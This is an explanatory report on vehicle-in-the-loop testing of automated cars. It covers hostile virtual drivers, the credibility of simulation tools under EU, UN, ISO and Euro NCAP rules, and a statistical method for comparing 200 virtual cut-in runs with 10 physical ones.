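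The runs can't give a crash rate, because the program does not reweight them to match how often each situation occurs in real traffic. They also can't rank two cars fairly, because the better car meets more aggressive traffic and may have just as many close calls. Engineers could instead raise the aggression in fixed steps and report the step at which each car first fails. To compare two versions of the same software, they could also run both with the same settings and sequence of random numbers, although reactive traffic will still diverge once the cars behave differently.

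### Whether a hostile driver is a fair test

If a car under test hits a virtual vehicle that ran a red light, the tested car's manufacturer may object that the other driver was at fault or that nobody drives like that. How much either objection matters depends on the aim of the test.

In a pass/fail test, it is unfair to fail a car for a crash that no driver could avoid. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the test vehicle would need to brake at 10 m/s² with no reaction time, which is about the limit on dry asphalt. Liu and colleagues exclude cases as infeasible when they demand harder braking than any driver in the recordings achieved. A stricter test of feasibility would put human drivers through the same virtual encounter. On the Polaris in Illinois, the person who drove using the altered video hit far fewer of the emerging pedestrians than the modular software did,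 which leaves little doubt that the software was to blame for most of its collisions.

Fault under traffic law is a poor criterion, because a car can often avoid a crash that someone else causes. Suppose another car approaches a red light at 15 m/s without slowing. Once it is less than 22.5 m from the stop line, it would have to brake harder than 5 m/s² to stop there. If the paths cross 10 m beyond the line, a test vehicle on a collision course at 30 mph is 29 m from the crossing point at that moment. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², it can stop in 18 m. If its software reacts only when the other car crosses the line, the test vehicle has just 9 m left and hits the other car at about 43 km/h.

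In a search, almost any failure is worth examining, provided the developers then consider how likely it is. Sun and colleagues describe a virtual car that cut in front of Autoware and made it brake to a standstill. Once the way was clear, Autoware pulled away very slowly, and the car behind ran into it. The researchers regard the slow start as a contributing cause, but the second driver's failure to react was also a hostile move. If the cut-in and the failure to react each have a weight of 1 in 1,000, the crash has a weight of one in a million in the estimated failure rate, and a developer might reasonably fix a common fault first.

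An estimate of how often the automated car crashes should count every crash, whoever is to blame. The human crash rate includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so leaving out the automated car's blameless crashes would bias the comparison in its favour. Hostile drivers can be included as long as they are weighted to appear as often in the estimate as on the road. This weighting isn't possible for behaviour that appears in no recording, such as that of a virtual driver that has learned to exploit a particular pattern in the software's driving. A crash caused by such behaviour should be listed as a fault but left out of the rate.

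## When an authority can accept the results

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. An approval authority checks the evidence that the model meets the rules, usually with help from a test organisation it has appointed. (In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.) If the evidence includes vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the authority must judge the test set-up as well as the car.

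### Credibility

A test tool is credible if there are documented grounds for trusting it for a stated purpose. High fidelity is not enough. A tyre model may match real tyres to within 1%, but an authority has no reason to trust its results if nobody recorded which version produced them or at what speeds the team compared it with a real car. Credibility also depends on the purpose, since a crude virtual car can be credible for testing the planner but not the camera software.

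Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, a simulation tool's credibility depends on what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. An assessor of a ViL cut-in test could ask about each of these five points.

| Question | What a useful answer would contain |
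|---|---|
| Which parts are simulated? | For example, the other cars, their drivers and the object list, with real brakes, steering and positioning |
| How did the team validate each part? | The sensor error model against drives behind a real car, the virtual drivers against recorded cut-ins, the delay by measurement |
| What range does the validation cover? | The speeds, gaps, road surfaces and weather in which the team made those comparisons |
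| How uncertain are the results? | How far plausible errors in position, heading and delay change the distance left between the cars |
| Which versions produced them? | The simulator, the map, the virtual drivers' settings, the car's software and the point of injection |

Under the EU rule, manufacturers must keep every version of the toolchain that produced approval data and be able to trace each result to its version. They must also be able to repeat any run of a random model exactly. Engineers can't repeat a whole ViL run exactly, because a real car never brakes in precisely the same place twice and reactive traffic responds to the difference. But they can repeat the simulated half by recording the test vehicle's movements and feeding them back to the traffic simulator with the same random numbers, which should make the virtual cars move exactly as they did in the original run.

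The main weakness of this approach is that most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls such assessments largely declarative and says the problem is worse when an outside supplier delivers the models. The EU text is also ambiguous about who judges the competence of the simulation team. It forbids the authority to "substitute its judgment" with the manufacturer's, which would normally mean that the authority has to judge for itself, but the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration.

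### Stability control, where "comparable" was enough

UN Regulation 140 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Once a manufacturer has tested one vehicle physically, it may use simulation to show that other versions of the same type comply. The manufacturer must first compare the simulator with a real car in the same manoeuvre. The simulator counts as valid if its output is "comparable", but the regulation sets no numerical tolerance.

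The test itself has exact limits. For example, one second after the driver finishes a sharp left-right steering movement, the car's rate of turn must be at most 35% of its peak. Suppose the simulation gives 31% for a new version. That is a safe pass if the simulator is usually within 2 percentage points of the real car, but not if it is sometimes 6 points too low. Two authorities could reasonably accept different simulators.

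The loose wording has probably mattered little for stability control, because the manoeuvre is fixed, there is no other traffic, and the new version closely resembles a tested car. None of these conditions holds when a virtual driver cuts in.

### The ISO specification of October 2026

On 7 October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, on the qualification of virtual test environments for automated driving systems. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. ISO (2026) describes it as a scheme, with criteria and procedures, for qualifying both open-loop and closed-loop environments. It doesn't cover the performance of the driving system or the validation of individual models, so a manufacturer that qualifies its simulator under the scheme still has to validate its radar model separately.

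Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels in the scheme: how the environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The third level matters because a good simulator gives poor evidence at speeds for which engineers haven't checked it.

It isn't clear whether the scheme covers tests with a real car. At the draft stage, ISO gave model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop testing as examples and added that the scheme "may extend" to hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop testing. The published scope omits both the examples and that remark. A manufacturer could sensibly apply the scheme to the simulated part of a vehicle-in-the-loop test, but it would need further evidence for the delay, the positioning and the injection, since these link the simulation to a real car.

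### The UN rules

In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185, which lets authorities approve cars with automated driving systems, and a parallel global technical regulation for countries, such as the United States, that don't use UN type approval (UNECE, 2026). UN News (2026) expected Regulation 185 to enter into force in about a month, but Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible because UN vehicle regulations normally take effect about half a year after adoption.

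The new rules contain few fixed tests and rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained this choice in the session reports collected under UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The evidence must come from virtual tests, track tests and real-world driving. Foretellix, which sells test software, quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether the "combined coverage" of all three is sufficient.

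A track run with virtual traffic is partly a virtual test and partly a track test. If a manufacturer counted the same 200 runs once as virtual tests and once as track tests, the coverage would look twice as good as it is. It would be more honest to count the braking and steering as track evidence and the encounter with the simulated car as virtual evidence.

The authority can also run confirmatory tests of its own. In April 2026 the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposed guidance under which these tests may be virtual, as long as they stay within what the toolchain can do. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body SAE, describes their purpose as checking that the manufacturer's tests are accurate. Virtual tests serve that purpose poorly if the authority borrows the manufacturer's simulator, because they will repeat its errors, such as placing virtual cars too far away. The UN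 guidance on interpreting the rules is still a draft, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

### The EU rule

The EU rule is stricter about physical tests. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for situations that are difficult to stage, if they show that its results correlate with physical tests. But simulation can't replace the compulsory track and road tests, which the authority has to conduct or witness. The cut-in tests have to include a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle as the other road user, if suitable dummies exist, and cover cases where it keeps its speed, accelerates or brakes. Some of the cut-ins must be so tight that the automated car can't avoid a collision.

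The rule defines vehicle-in-the-loop testing as a virtual method, so the credibility requirements apply to it. But it also defines a proving ground as a place where testers may introduce other traffic by using dummies or stimulating the sensors with artificial signals. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a track run with simulated radar echoes is a physical test.

Two other provisions make that argument difficult. Anything that stands in for a real road user must have the characteristics that matter to the car's sensors, and a virtual car in an object list has none. Any change made to the driving system for a test must not affect the result, and rewiring the radar's connection to inject virtual cars is such a change. It therefore seems safest to treat ViL runs as additional evidence. The manufacturer also has to show that the car drives safely in conditions that the physical tests leave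 out, and ViL runs can help with that.

According to the non-binding *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the authority must approve simulation tools before the manufacturer uses them in the approval procedure. A manufacturer that completes 200 ViL runs and only then presents its set-up may have to repeat the runs. Under the same guidance, the authority has to carry out some physical tests but can decide how many.

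The EU has so far limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Real obstacles are cheap and fairly safe to use at such speeds, so ViL is less useful for valet parking than for motorway driving.

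### Euro NCAP and China

Euro NCAP has accepted simulated results since January 2026 under its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then predicts the car's result for each combination of speeds and positions. Euro NCAP picks some combinations at random and tests them physically. If fewer than 75% of these physical tests in a group of scenarios match the simulation, Euro NCAP rejects the simulated results for that group.

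For a car approaching another from behind, the provisional limits are 0.2 seconds for the time to collision when the brakes come on, 1 m for the distance left, and 1 m/s for the speed at impact. The simulation may assume perfect perception. The protocol doesn't mention ViL and assumes a simulated vehicle, so a manufacturer would have to ask whether ViL results qualify. The same checks would work for ViL results.

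The 75% rule is lenient when there are few checks. With ten checks, at least eight have to match, and a simulation that matched reality only 60% of the time would still pass about one time in six.

In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN working party that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft global rule and adds more detailed provisions. It is unclear whether those provisions allow an authority to accept ViL results.

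### 200 virtual cut-ins and 10 physical ones

Suppose a manufacturer submits results from 200 ViL cut-in runs, none of which ended in a collision, and from 10 physical runs with a soft dummy car to an authority. The virtual cars entered the driving software through the object list.

The 10 physical runs need to repeat 10 of the virtual ones, with the same speeds, gaps and software version. Otherwise the results can't be compared. The authority should choose which runs to repeat after it has received all 200 results, so that the manufacturer can't prepare for them. Ten runs are enough to cover each of the EU rule's three kinds of motion about three times. Because the dummy is a car, the rule's cut-ins by motorcycles and bicycles would need separate physical runs.

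Matching verdicts aren't enough, because 10 agreeing pairs still allow a disagreement rate of up to 26%, or 52 of the 200 runs. The distances between the cars are more informative. Let $\bar d$ be the average amount by which the physical runs came closer to a collision than their virtual counterparts, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of those differences. A virtual run can then count as a pass if its smallest gap $g$ satisfies

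$$g > \bar d + k\,s$$

Statisticians have tabulated $k$. For 10 pairs it is 3.98, if the limit has to hold for 99% of runs with 95% confidence. If the physical runs came 0.3 m closer on average than the virtual ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the limit is 0.3 + 3.98 × 0.25, or about 1.3 m. If 140 of 200 virtual runs left a gap larger than 1.3 m, the authority can count those 140. The other 60 remain undecided, although none of them ended in a collision. With 30 pairs instead of 10, $k$ would fall to 3.06 and the limit to just under 1.1 m.

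The calculation assumes that the differences follow a bell-shaped distribution and don't depend on the situation, so the authority should check whether they grow with speed. If the physical runs came 0.1 m closer at 30 km/h and 0.6 m closer at 60 km/h, a single average would understate the difference at 60 km/h. If any physical run ends in a collision where the virtual one passed, none of the 200 should count until the manufacturer has found the cause.

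The physical runs are also the only ones in which the car had to detect anything. Suppose its sensors recognise the dummy 0.3 seconds later than the object list reported the virtual car in the virtual runs. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap is then 1.5 m smaller when braking starts, and few of the 200 virtual runs will stay above the limit. The manufacturer can add the 0.3 seconds to its sensor model and repeat the virtual runs, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. But it will then have used the 10 physical runs to adjust the model, so it will need new physical runs to test the model.

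Even if everything matches, the 200 runs are evidence only about the car's decisions and braking on the kind of surface used in the physical runs. Ten encounters with one type of dummy in daylight provide little evidence of whether the car would recognise a motorcycle at night.

### Replacing physical tests or choosing them

The aims Siemens lists for virtual tests include building confidence in the safety of the whole system or the performance of its parts, and finding difficult situations to test physically. ViL results can build that confidence in an approval only if they replace some physical tests. Authorities have good reasons to allow this, because a dummy test covers few combinations, the tightest cut-ins can damage the car, and ViL still uses the real brakes and tyres. Under the EU rule, testers are to avoid significant damage where other means of validation exist.

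The reasons for using ViL only to choose physical tests are that there is little evidence that virtual and real encounters lead to the same verdicts, and that the authority depends on the manufacturer's account. Andreas Richter, an engineering manager at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, takes a middle position in Autonomous Vehicle International, expecting simulation to extend testing to boundary conditions and real-world tests to verify a sample.

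Vehicle-in-the-loop results need less credibility when they are used to choose physical tests than when they replace them, because a false alarm wastes only an hour or so on the track. False confidence is more serious. If the virtual car always appears too far away, dangerous cut-ins look easy and nobody selects them for a physical test. The authority should therefore draw some of its physical tests at random from the runs that the car passed comfortably, as Euro NCAP's spot checks can do.

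For now, it seems reasonable to let ViL runs replace physical tests only outside the compulsory list, and only where the car passed by a wide margin. If random checks on several models kept confirming the virtual results, an authority would have its own record to rely on and could accept smaller margins.
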